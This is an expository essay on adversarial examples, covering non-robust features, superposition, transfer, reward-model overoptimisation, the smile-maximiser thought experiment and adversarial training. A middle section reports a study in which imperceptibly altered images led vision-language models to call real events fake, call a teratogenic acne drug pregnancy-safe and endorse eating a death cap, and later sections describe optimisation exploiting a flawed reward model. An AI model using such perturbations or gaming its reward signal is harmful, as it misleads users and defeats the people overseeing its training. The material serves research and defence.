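Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number, on a scale where its average is 0 and its variance is 1. With two classes, labelled y = −1 and y = +1, a feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ,

where E is the average over the training distribution. It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if

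E[inf y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ,

where inf is the lowest value that an attacker can reach with any permitted perturbation δ. A useful, non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can turn its average correlation with the label negative.

Suppose each image has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, which average 1 and 0.01 in class +1, and −1 and −0.01 in class −1. Within each class, the coordinates are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.01. The sign of either coordinate alone gives the right label 84% of the time, and each has a usefulness of 0.71. If an attacker can move each image by a distance of up to 0.02, the robust usefulness of x₁ is still 0.69, but that of x₂ is −0.71.

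The most accurate classifier for these images gives x₂ a hundred times the weight of x₁ and gets 92% right. Its boundary, x₁ + 100x₂ = 0, is the same tilted line as in the earlier two-coordinate example, though here the tilt raises accuracy from 84% to 92%. But perturbations of length 0.02 reduce this classifier's accuracy to 50%, while a classifier that used only x₁ would stay at about 84%.

Ilyas and colleagues analyse problems of this kind and attribute the vulnerability to a mismatch between two measures of distance. The limit on the attacker's change is the same length in every direction. For a classifier that fits the data, the size of a change is relative to the ordinary variation in that direction, so a shift of 0.02 is tiny along x₁ and very large along x₂.

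### A training set with every label wrong

To test whether photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and used it to build a new training set. They relabeled each training image with the next class in the list, so birds became "cat" and cats became "deer". They then perturbed each image over 100 gradient steps to make the network output the new label. The perturbation had a length of at most 0.5, or about 2.3 of the 255 brightness steps per pixel value. To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary photographs that are all mislabeled.

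The researchers trained a new network from scratch on this collection and tested it on unaltered test images with their correct labels. It got 43.7% right, where guessing would give 10%. When they chose each image's new label at random instead, the network got 63.3% right. A network trained in the usual way got 95.3%. They repeated the experiment on part of ImageNet, grouped into nine classes, and got 64.4% with shifted labels and 87.9% with random ones. Those figures are harder to interpret because dogs make up 118 of the 203 original ImageNet classes in the nine groups.

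A person who learned from the shifted labels would call every ordinary cat a deer and score close to zero. The new network would also have done badly if the perturbations had merely exploited quirks of the first network, because it would have learned to connect labels with quirks that ordinary photographs don't contain. Its success means a perturbation toward "cat" adds something that real photographs of cats also contain.

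The shifted collection is also a case of underdefined examples. A classifier can fit it by recognising the visible object and naming the next class, or by recognising the faint pattern and naming the class it belongs to. The two rules give the same answer on every training image but different answers on every ordinary test image. The new network's answers matched the faint-pattern rule on 43.7% of the test images and the visible-object rule on 16.2%. When Ilyas and colleagues built the collection with an adversarially trained network, whose answers such small perturbations seldom change, the figures were 5.8% and 65.5%. So the network can learn the visible-object rule, and does when the faint patterns are missing.

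The panda example left open whether networks depend on fine patterns that distinguish the classes. This experiment partly answers that question by showing that such patterns exist, at least in CIFAR-10, and that networks can learn them. It doesn't measure how much an ordinary network relies on them when visible features are also present and indicate the same label.

### Images rebuilt from robust features

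In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from the training set. For each training image, they recorded the last-layer activations of an adversarially trained network. They then adjusted the pixels of another, randomly chosen image until it produced nearly the same activations, and gave it the first image's label. Nothing in the random starting image, visible or invisible, is connected with that label, so only the features used by the robust network should predict it. As a control, they made a second training set in the same way with an ordinary network. The table gives the CIFAR-10 test accuracy of networks trained on each set.

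| Training images and method | Unaltered test images | Perturbations up to 0.25 | Perturbations up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Images rebuilt from an ordinary network, ordinary training | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Images rebuilt from a robust network, ordinary training | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

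Ordinary training thus produces a fairly robust network if the images lack the features that make it fragile. The architecture or gradient descent alone therefore can't explain the fragility, since neither changed. But rebuilding the images filters out those features imperfectly, and the network trained on them is much less robust than the network whose features were used to rebuild them. Part of the gap is because rebuilt images differ from ordinary ones. The trained network's robust accuracy on rebuilt test images was 62.5% for perturbations up to 0.25.

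### Errors that carry no features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that adversarial examples don't have to contain useful features. He trained one ResNet-18 as the target and ten more from different random seeds. At each step, his attack pushes the target toward the wrong label and the other ten toward the correct one, so the remaining changes should affect only the target. He then repeated the experiment with shifted labels, using both a standard attack and his own. The table also includes transfer, the share of attacks that make a freshly trained network give the same wrong label.

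| Attack and budget | Fools the target | Transfers to a new network | Correct labels after retraining | Shifted labels after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8 brightness steps per pixel value | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, same budget | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, total length 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, same budget | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

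Nakkiran's examples fool the target almost every time, but a new network trained on them learns nothing useful about ordinary images. A network can therefore have both kinds of weakness, and the kind that researchers find depends on how they search. When Nakkiran used standard attacks with the per-pixel budget, the retrained network followed the visible objects more often than the faint patterns, the reverse of what Ilyas and colleagues found. His budget for total length was five times theirs, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but retrained networks evidently don't always follow the faint patterns more often.

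Nakkiran also constructed a problem that he argues has no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. Each image is all black or all white, with pixel values near −1 or +1 and slight random noise in each pixel, and 10% of the images have the wrong label. A simple linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 trained to fit 99.9% of 10,000 such images changes its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. Nakkiran suggests that the network learns the right boundary early on, and that fitting the mislabelled images then makes it overly sensitive to small differences. Stopping after one pass through the examples gives a robust classifier.

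Nakkiran also calls the definition of a non-robust feature vacuous. For any robust feature, one can define a function that agrees with it on every natural image but has the opposite sign on images just outside that set. This function is useful and non-robust, so every collection of images has such features. Goh (2019) raised a related difficulty in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* by adding a useless, fragile feature to a useful, robust one. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows such mixtures but argue that these mixtures couldn't have produced the result with shifted labels. A small perturbation would reverse only the useless part, so a new network would learn to associate the useful part with the wrong class.

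Another objection is that the perturbations may also slightly change visible features, which is called leakage. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can change it by 0.1. With random labels, the feature starts out uncorrelated with the label, but moving it toward the assigned label in each image creates a small correlation that a network can learn from. With shifted labels, leakage can't create this correlation, because a dog labelled "cat" still has a value of −0.9 after the attack, which indicates a dog.

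Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this with ten features that he could prove were robust. A linear classifier that used only those features, trained on the randomly labelled images, got 23.5% of the CIFAR-10 test set right. (He compares this with 88%, but that is the ImageNet result; the CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%.) Trained on the images with shifted labels, it got 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. So the 63.3% overstates what non-robust features can do alone, and the 43.7% for shifted labels is better evidence.

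Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied for the original team in *Discussion and Author Responses*. They claim that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so removing bugs from networks won't remove the vulnerability. They say they never meant that all adversarial examples do, or that the images alone are responsible. Eric Wallace had objected that the new network merely learns what the first network had learned, because the perturbations pass on information from correctly labelled images. Engstrom and colleagues agree that this happens, but argue that it can help on ordinary photographs only if the perturbations contain features that are useful there.

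The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both accept that standard attacks usually change a predictive pattern, and that other attacks can work without changing one. Neither side's experiments measure how much of a network's vulnerability comes from predictive patterns and how much from other causes, which would determine how much improved training alone could achieve.

### Why one network's adversarial examples fool another

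Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that separately trained networks make the same mistake on the same altered image. According to *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, this is hard to reconcile with the natural idea that gradient descent leaves random quirks wherever it has no examples. The idea does fit the networks with random first layers that D'Amour and colleagues analysed, where a shift designed for one network hardly affected another. But with the standard attacks that Nakkiran used, more than half of the examples transferred to a network that had not been used to make them.

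If networks trained on similar photographs learn the same predictive patterns, a perturbation that reverses those patterns should fool them all. To test a more specific version of this prediction, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on images that they had perturbed with a ResNet-50 and given shifted labels. The architectures that did best on ordinary test photographs after this training were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples when trained normally instead. According to Engstrom and colleagues, Nakkiran's attacks fit the same trend, since they neither transfer nor teach a new network anything useful. But five architectures are a small sample, and an architecture that is generally better at learning CIFAR-10 might score higher on both measures.

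Other accounts predict transfer less directly. Near-linearity explains why small changes add up, but a perturbation aligned with one network's weights works on another network only if their weights are similar. If a class region fills most of the input space, as Salvatore and colleagues propose, every image is close to a wrong label in each network, but the shortest path to that label could differ between networks. To explain transfer, both accounts also need a reason for networks to become alike, and shared features in the data would be one.

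### More features than dimensions

Networks can also become vulnerable through the way they store features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied superposition, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions, using small networks. A layer that outputs n numbers has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, so if it represents more than n features, some of their directions must overlap. The overlap does little harm as long as most features are absent from most inputs, because overlapping features then seldom occur together.

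Suppose a network must fit the evidence for four classes into two numbers. It stores the evidence for "panda" minus the evidence for "ship" in one, and the evidence for "gibbon" minus the evidence for "truck" in the other. For an image with 0.6 units of evidence for "panda", 0.5 for "gibbon" and none for the rest, the numbers are 0.6 and 0.5, and the network correctly answers "panda". Adding 0.2 units of evidence for "ship" lowers the first number to 0.4, and the network switches to "gibbon", although the image still has more evidence for "panda" than for any other class. With four numbers, one for each class, the ship evidence would not have affected the comparison between panda and gibbon.

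In general, the network stores each feature i as a direction vᵢ with strength aᵢ. When it reads out feature j, it gets

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ),

where the sum runs over all the other features. The sum is the interference, and it is small on ordinary images because most strengths are zero. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, explain how an attacker can make it large by activating many features slightly. If a hundred features each overlap with the target direction by 0.1, raising each by only 0.05 adds 0.5 to the target. These features may have nothing in common except their overlap with the target, which would explain why perturbations look like noise.

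Gorton and Lewis tested this in thirty small networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them, varying how often each feature occurred. The rarer the features, the more of them a network packed into each dimension and the more vulnerable it generally became, though vulnerability dipped where features formed opposite pairs. Making networks more robust through adversarial training also reduced the packing. In one comparison, features overlapped about twice as much in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

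Gorton and Lewis's evidence from a practical network is weaker. Nobody can directly count the features in a ResNet-18, so they trained sparse autoencoders to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of features at a time. The autoencoders did this more accurately for adversarially trained networks, as expected if those networks have less superposition. A strong attack also activated 2.8 times as many features in the last stage as ordinary images did. But they couldn't change the amount of superposition in the ResNet-18 to test whether this affected its robustness.

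*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) predicts which perturbations will fool small networks that compress the evidence for several classes into fewer dimensions and then pick the class with the most evidence. The researchers know the evidence, so they can recompute the correct class after a perturbation instead of assuming that it stays the same. The predicted best attack for changing the network's answer from class j to class k changes each input in proportion to how well the direction that represents it lines up with wₖ − wⱼ, where wⱼ and wₖ are the directions that the network reads for the two classes. Attacks found by ordinary gradient search matched this prediction with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. When the networks had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced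 no adversarial examples at any perturbation size tested.

Stevinson and colleagues also used these networks to study transfer. In the four-class example, a network that stored panda minus truck and gibbon minus ship would resist the earlier attack, because the added ship evidence would count against "gibbon". Which classes a network pairs depends partly on which ones occur together in its data. When the inputs were independent, different seeds led to different arrangements, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Coupling the inputs in pairs raised this to 33%, and a pattern of correlation that linked all the classes raised it to 98%. This explanation predicts transfer in more detail than the feature account does, and the researchers tested it by changing the data directly, though only in artificial networks.

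They then trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, with a narrow layer before the final scores. For CIFAR-10 networks with two numbers in that layer, the overlap between class directions predicted well how an attack would affect classes other than the original and the target (a correlation of 0.89). With ten numbers, one for each class, the correlation was 0.16. The two-number networks labelled only 58.7% of ordinary images correctly, so the strongest result comes from an unusually poor classifier. Attacks also succeeded on the ten-number networks, although overlap in the last layer explains little about them. Increasing the penalty on large weights made networks without a narrow layer use fewer dimensions, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but isn't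 necessary for them.

Superposition may be compatible with the relabelling experiment. In the four-class example, the most efficient attack raises the evidence for "gibbon" and "ship" and lowers it for "panda" and "truck". A new network would learn something correct about gibbons from the added gibbon evidence, but not from the ship evidence. Gorton and Lewis propose a similar explanation, in which perturbations mix useful features with interference, but they don't test it. However, Ilyas and colleagues look for the cause of a feature's fragility mainly in the photographs, while Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features it overlaps with.

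### Artefacts of the network

Buckner (2020), in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, argues that some non-robust features may be artefacts rather than patterns in the world or random errors. Artefacts are systematic patterns that arise from the interaction between an instrument and what it measures. In the Doppler effect, for example, the pitch of a train's horn seems to fall as the train passes. A naive listener might conclude that the horn itself has changed, but someone who understands the effect can use it to estimate the train's speed.

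His closest comparison is the Gibbs phenomenon. When engineers add up smooth waves to approximate a signal with a sudden jump, the sum overshoots near the jump. Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump but never removes it. The overshoot reliably shows where the jump is but gives the wrong value for the signal there. A pattern produced by a network's own processing could likewise predict the label while misrepresenting the object.

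Buckner suggests that using such patterns may be legitimate once people know how they arise and what they can be trusted to predict. There is a precedent in image-generating networks. Early versions left checkerboard patterns in their pictures, which researchers traced to particular design choices and learned to reduce. He also allows that some non-robust features may be genuine patterns beyond human perception, just as animals with four kinds of colour receptor see differences that most people can't. An earlier version of the essay, *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), suggests that people may lack the acuity for these features or be unable to take in patterns spread across a whole image.

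The relabelling experiment can't separate these possibilities, because an artefact can be predictive too. Transfer narrows the possibilities somewhat, since an artefact would have to arise in much the same way in several architectures. But deciding whether a pattern is an artefact requires a theory of its origins, which Buckner says researchers don't yet have.

### The question that the labels posed

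Buckner connects the dispute to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before a certain date or blue after it. Every emerald examined before that date fits "emeralds are grue" and "emeralds are green" equally well. W. V. Quine answered that evolution has shaped which features strike people as natural. Non-robust features are unnatural in this sense, since changing them alters a network's answer but not a person's. But Quine also expected mature sciences to replace intuitive similarity with whatever features predicted best, so being unnatural doesn't make a feature wrong.

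A training set gives a label for each image without specifying that a classifier should use natural features. The training procedure therefore favors any classifier that works on images from the same source. In the two-coordinate example, the classifier that uses the faint coordinate is the best possible by that standard. People also wanted changes that they can't see to make no difference, but the labels don't include that requirement. Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a human phenomenon because people chose the measure of similarity by which the network fails. On this view, a network that calls the altered panda a gibbon has extrapolated reasonably from the labels, using evidence that nothing in its training ruled out.

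Using such evidence can make a classifier more accurate, as with the surgeons' ink marks in photographs of skin lesions. Training it to answer the narrower question therefore requires an additional step, such as altering the images or restricting what the network may use. Nakkiran's black and white squares are different because the most accurate classifier for them is also robust. In that case, the network failed at the task defined by the labels, and stopping training earlier was enough to prevent the failure.

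Nakkiran also points out that correct labels don't guarantee that a network learns the intended classifier. Suppose someone perturbs every cat in CIFAR-10 toward "deer", every bird toward "cat", and so on through the list of classes, but leaves the labels unchanged. A person checking the training set would find nothing wrong with it, but the faint deer pattern now goes with the label "cat", and the faint cat pattern with "bird". By the symmetry of the labels, the result of Ilyas and colleagues implies that a network trained on these images would predict the previous class in the list 43.7% of the time, calling cats birds and dogs deer.

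## What happens when something searches for the boundary's errors

A classifier that relies on fragile patterns can still label almost every ordinary photograph correctly. How much its few remaining errors matter depends on where its inputs come from. If they are drawn at random from the training distribution, the classifier mislabels them only as often as its error rate implies, but a search for inputs that the classifier will accept can find errors almost every time.

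### Rare errors and large searches

Suppose a classifier screens designs for a machine part and wrongly approves one in every ten million bad designs. A test on 10,000 random bad designs would have only a 0.1% chance of finding a wrong approval. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in ten million, a tester would need about 30 million correct rejections in a row.

Suppose an engineer runs the classifier on a billion designs and keeps the ones it approves. It wrongly approves about 100. If only one of the billion designs is good, and the classifier approves it, then 100 of the 101 approvals are wrong, or about 99%. To cut that share to 1%, the error rate would have to fall to about one in a hundred billion.

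This result depends on good designs being rare. If half of the billion were good, the classifier would wrongly approve about 50 bad ones, which would hardly matter among 500 million correct approvals. But people search through a billion candidates mainly when good ones are hard to find.

The engineer in this example tries designs at random. A search can instead follow the classifier's gradient, as the fast gradient sign method does. A single calculation may then find an error that random sampling would almost never find.

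A comment on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes a related problem for networks that learn to imitate their training data. Suppose fewer than one in 10¹⁰⁰ random sequences of button presses gets past the first boss in a video game. A training set of a million random sequences will contain none that do. A network trained on it may imitate random play very well, but its training hardly constrains what it produces when someone asks for a sequence with a high score. Another participant adds that such sequences are too rare to affect the loss, so a low loss is almost no evidence of how well the network has learned them.

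### Altered images shown to AI assistants

Vision-language models take an image and a question and reply in text. People use them to check whether a news picture is real or to choose between two products. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether slightly altered images can make these models answer confidently about something the user doesn't see.

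For each test, the researchers chose a photograph and a target, either another picture or a phrase. They then altered the photograph so that several public CLIP networks would represent it much as they represent the target. They usually changed each pixel value by at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps. They had no access to the internal workings of the commercial models they tested, so the attack could succeed only if changes designed to fool the CLIP networks also fooled those models.

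In one experiment, researchers altered eight photographs of well-documented events, including the Moon landing and the surrender of Japan in 1945, toward the phrase "fake news". They asked each of six models about each picture five times, and another language model judged whether each answer called the event fake.

| Model | Answers calling the event fake |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100% |
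| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% |
| GPT 5.4 | 67.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen 3.6 Plus were each right more than half the time according to Zhang and colleagues' figures, although the researchers write that only Claude Opus 4.6 was. For seven of the eight photographs, every model gave the wrong answer at least once.

To test the models' advice, the researchers also altered a picture of Roaccutane, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, to resemble a prenatal supplement. Five of six models called it safe during pregnancy in all five attempts, while the sixth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, recognised the drug and gave a warning. Given an altered photograph of a death cap, one of the most poisonous mushrooms, Grok agreed with a user's recommendation to eat it.

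The researchers also showed the models a $50 watch beside a $440 one. All the models recommended the $440 watch at first, but they all switched to the $50 watch after the researchers altered its picture toward a $10,000 Rolex.

Causing any error was much easier than causing a particular one. Given 90 altered portraits of public figures, four models failed to name the real person in 84% to 96% of cases, but named the person the researchers had chosen in only 22% to 54%.

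Zhang and colleagues picked the photographs and targets by hand, and some combinations worked better than others. Pictures with prominent text were harder to use, probably because the models can read it, and the drug packages needed changes of up to 32 brightness steps. Even the smaller changes could be visible at high resolution. Longer answers sometimes named the hidden target, which could alert a careful user. But the researchers used only standard techniques, and a real attacker could test many versions in private and publish the one that worked. The models date from early 2026 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for later models.

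### Why an invisible change might matter

Critics have long doubted that tiny perturbations are a realistic threat. As Zhang and colleagues summarise the objection, an attacker can often defeat a vision system with a sticker or an unusual picture, neither of which has to be invisible. Goodfellow's unaltered photograph of an apple in a mesh bag is an example of such a picture. If adversarial examples also hardly ever occur naturally, as Goodfellow believes, most users could ignore them.

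Zhang and colleagues reply that invisibility matters when a person looks at the same picture as a model and relies on the model's answer. In the mushroom example, Grok would also have approved a photograph of edible oyster mushrooms, but readers would then have seen what an edible mushroom looks like. With the altered photograph, they see a death cap and read that it is safe. I find this convincing for such cases, but it is a weaker reply to the critics when nobody compares the picture with the model's answer, as when a camera controls a machine.

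*Ironing Out the Squiggles* gives a different reply, which doesn't require an attacker. If a network's category "bird" includes many obvious non-birds, the people who trained it don't understand what it has learned. That becomes a practical problem when they use the network to guide a search of their own.

### A machine that seeks smiles

In 2001, Bill Hibbard proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then build these learned recognisers into more powerful machines as their source of reward. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard answered that a superintelligent machine would recognise human expressions better than people do, and that nobody should assume it would miss a distinction people find trivial.

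Yudkowsky responds that being able to tell two things apart doesn't mean putting them in different classes. A machine could easily detect that a molecular smiley face differs from a person's smile and still label both "smile". Its training examples don't determine how to label the molecular smiley face, and greater intelligence doesn't change that.

Testing might not reveal the difference either. While the machine is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it appears to work. It can make the molecular faces only once it has the technology.

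Yudkowsky adds that a perfect smile detector wouldn't solve the problem, because the machine could wire people's faces into permanent smiles. The boundary would then be where the programmers wanted it, but smiles would still be the wrong thing to maximise.

### Optimising against a learned score

The smile machine is a thought experiment, but developers of language models do something similar on a smaller scale. They show people pairs of answers, record which one each person prefers, and train a network called a reward model to predict these preferences. The reward model scores each answer, and the developers adjust the language model to produce answers with higher scores.

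*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of how this can go wrong. A language model produces answer A 49% of the time, answer B 49% and answer C 2%. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a flawed scorer gives them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64 because it rewards a superficial property of C. The scorer looks sound on ordinary samples, where its scores have a correlation of 0.88 with true quality.

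Suppose the model produces n answers and we keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n. The scorer always ranks C above A and A above B, so the averages can be calculated from the chance that each answer appears among the n.

| Answers sampled (n) | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

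Sampling more answers at first mostly replaces B with A, but later mostly replaces A with C. The score rises throughout, so someone who watches only the score sees no sign of trouble.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect in real language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights) in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers held out a tenth for testing and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and used the gold score as the true quality.

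To compare amounts of optimisation, they measured how far the distribution of answers had moved from the original one. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities of answer y before and after optimisation. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for a thousand samples. With d = √KL, the gold score followed the curve

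R = d(α − βd)

for best-of-n, where α and β are constants fitted to the data. For reinforcement learning, which changes the language model's weights so that answers with high scores become more likely, the curve was

R = d(α − β ln d).

The true score rises at first, while the α term dominates, then falls as the β term comes to dominate. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true score peaks at about 150 samples, and the whole gain is lost at about 24 million.

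Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, which is better evidence than a good fit to data already seen. Larger proxies had a smaller β for both methods, so the true score fell less. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its true score peaked at almost the same KL. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had about the same effect as stopping early, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

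Random noise in the proxy can't easily explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Choosing high scores then partly selects for high noise, so quality rises less than the score does. If the noise varies as much as quality does, quality still rises by half a point on average for each extra point of proxy score.

Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the proxy may learn to reward length, and optimisation can then produce answers far longer than anyone wants. Such pairs don't distinguish "longer is better" from "more informative is better", just as the photographs in the tank story didn't distinguish tanks from clouds.

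On this account, new labels should help, because people can compare the new, longer answers. If developers split the optimisation into k equal stages and retrain the reward model between them, the formula predicts an additional gain of βd ln k. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same across stages, and Gao and colleagues didn't test it.

The experiment is also limited because its labels come from the gold model instead of a person. It measures how far a proxy departs from those labels, but labels can differ from what people want. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. They also expect their curves not to hold for systems capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately.

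*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. But quality doesn't always rise and then fall under an imperfect scorer. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a scorer that adds the same constant to every true score still ranks all answers correctly, so best-of-n under it does no harm. It also cites work by Khalaf and colleagues in which quality can improve steadily, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. The outcome depends on whether the scorer's errors favour the answers that optimisation reaches.

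### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but not by a clear rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, every possible answer has an independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ. Comparisons give information only about the answers compared, and M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. The best of N random draws from a normal distribution is about σ√(2 ln N) above the average, which limits what anyone can gain from the data. A similar argument limits the gain from a KL budget of K to σ√(2K). Together they give

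gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

A developer should therefore let K grow roughly as the logarithm of M. Returns on data diminish quickly. If p is 1, doubling the gain possible with a thousand comparisons takes about eight trillion.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then found the highest gold score each could reach on new prompts with up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 99.0% for ln M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The advantage of √(ln M) over ln M was clearer for the larger proxies.

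The slow growth is well supported in this setting, but its exact form is less certain. The theory explains why gains stop but not why quality falls, since its limit applies even to someone who makes the best possible use of the data. It also treats qualities as independent, so it leaves out most of what a network does when it generalises from one answer to another.

### Whether the squiggles can be removed

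Larger reward models and more data reduce the damage from optimisation. Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, disagree about whether increasing both far enough could remove a network's hidden errors. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes their 2018 exchange.

Yudkowsky expects gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever it learns, meaning inputs outside the training data that seem typical of it but receive a label people didn't intend. He doubted that, by the time people tried to build human-level AI with machine learning, Goodfellow or anyone else would have developed a competitive method without squiggles that a powerful intelligence could find. He thought the attempt was worth a billion dollars if Goodfellow could use the money, but he didn't think more computing power alone would be enough. He also argued that people can't assume, as they can with gradient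 descent, that a process powerful enough to learn the human boundary in full detail is neutral.

Christiano guessed that labelling every perturbation of a natural image correctly takes a larger network, and therefore more data, than labelling most of them correctly. He expected adversarial training to make a network robust to such perturbations if the network was large enough and had enough data, and he asked whether Yudkowsky predicted the opposite.

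The two predictions don't quite conflict, because Christiano was writing about perturbations of natural images, whereas Yudkowsky meant any input that a powerful intelligence could find. A network could resist every small change to a photograph and still accept a molecular smiley face.

Zack Davis, who wrote *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), cautiously leans toward Christiano's view, though he describes himself as inexpert. He is impressed that attacks on adversarially trained networks can also change what people see, and he thinks non-robust features and high-dimensional geometry explain most adversarial examples. He thinks better methods and more computation may be enough. He also considers it less likely that programmers would leave something essential out of a machine's values, now that image generators reliably include details such as nostrils on faces. But he warns that a function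 that is right about almost all natural inputs isn't safe to use for an enormous search.

The attacks on vision-language models show that the problem remained in widely used systems in 2026. In *When Images Fool AI Models*, published in Communications of the ACM, Alex Robey of Carnegie Mellon University describes progress on defences as flat, with no significant breakthrough in five years. This is evidence against an easy solution, but it doesn't refute Christiano's prediction, which was about networks with enough capacity, data and adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues didn't know how the developers had trained the commercial models, so they couldn't tell whether those models met these conditions.

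One reader of Davis's essay doubts that most useful categories have boundaries smooth enough for a robust classifier. A tiny change to a business plan can sometimes decide whether the business succeeds. This seldom matters for ordinary plans, but it may matter for one that a search has selected. Another participant replies that some function from plans to profits exists, however complicated, and that the failure to learn it is a limitation of the tools.

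Another objection is that adversarial training treats symptoms, by making a network rely less on particular features. A commenter replies that larger networks make more human-like mistakes, citing a vision network with 22 billion parameters that follows shape over texture 87% of the time, close to the human figure of 96%. The objector asks whether size caused this or whether researchers deliberately worked toward it.

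The same objector argues that adversarial training needs a limit on what the attacker may do and a correct label for every altered input. Researchers have both for small changes to photographs, but not for a powerful system that searches through all possible actions. Asking people to label the new cases would be slow and expensive, and adversarial examples may fool people too.

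## Adversarial training and the labels it assigns near each example

Adversarial training uses the rule that every input within a distance ε of a training example has the same label as that example. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the method to active learning, in which a learner picks new inputs and a person labels them, except that here a "heuristic labeler" copies labels from nearby points instead of a person assigning them. The rule determines some of the labels that the training examples leave undecided, and it is correct wherever the true class stays the same throughout that distance.

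Ordinary training doesn't favour classifiers that follow this rule, because it measures the loss only at the examples. Some classifiers can't follow it well however they are trained. A network with enough hidden units can produce a score that stays nearly constant around each example and still differs between examples, but a single weighted sum can't, because its score changes at the same rate everywhere.

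### Training on attacked digits

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on MNIST with a loss that averages two terms:

½J(θ, x, y) + ½J(θ, x + ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), y).

Adversarial training combines the ordinary loss on a digit with the loss on a copy that the fast gradient sign method has altered to fool the current network. Because the weights keep changing, new perturbations are computed throughout training. With ε = 0.25, adversarial training reduced the error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. In a network with 1,600 units per layer, it also reduced the error rate on ordinary digits from 1.14% to an average of 0.78%. But when the adversarially trained network misclassified an attacked digit, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

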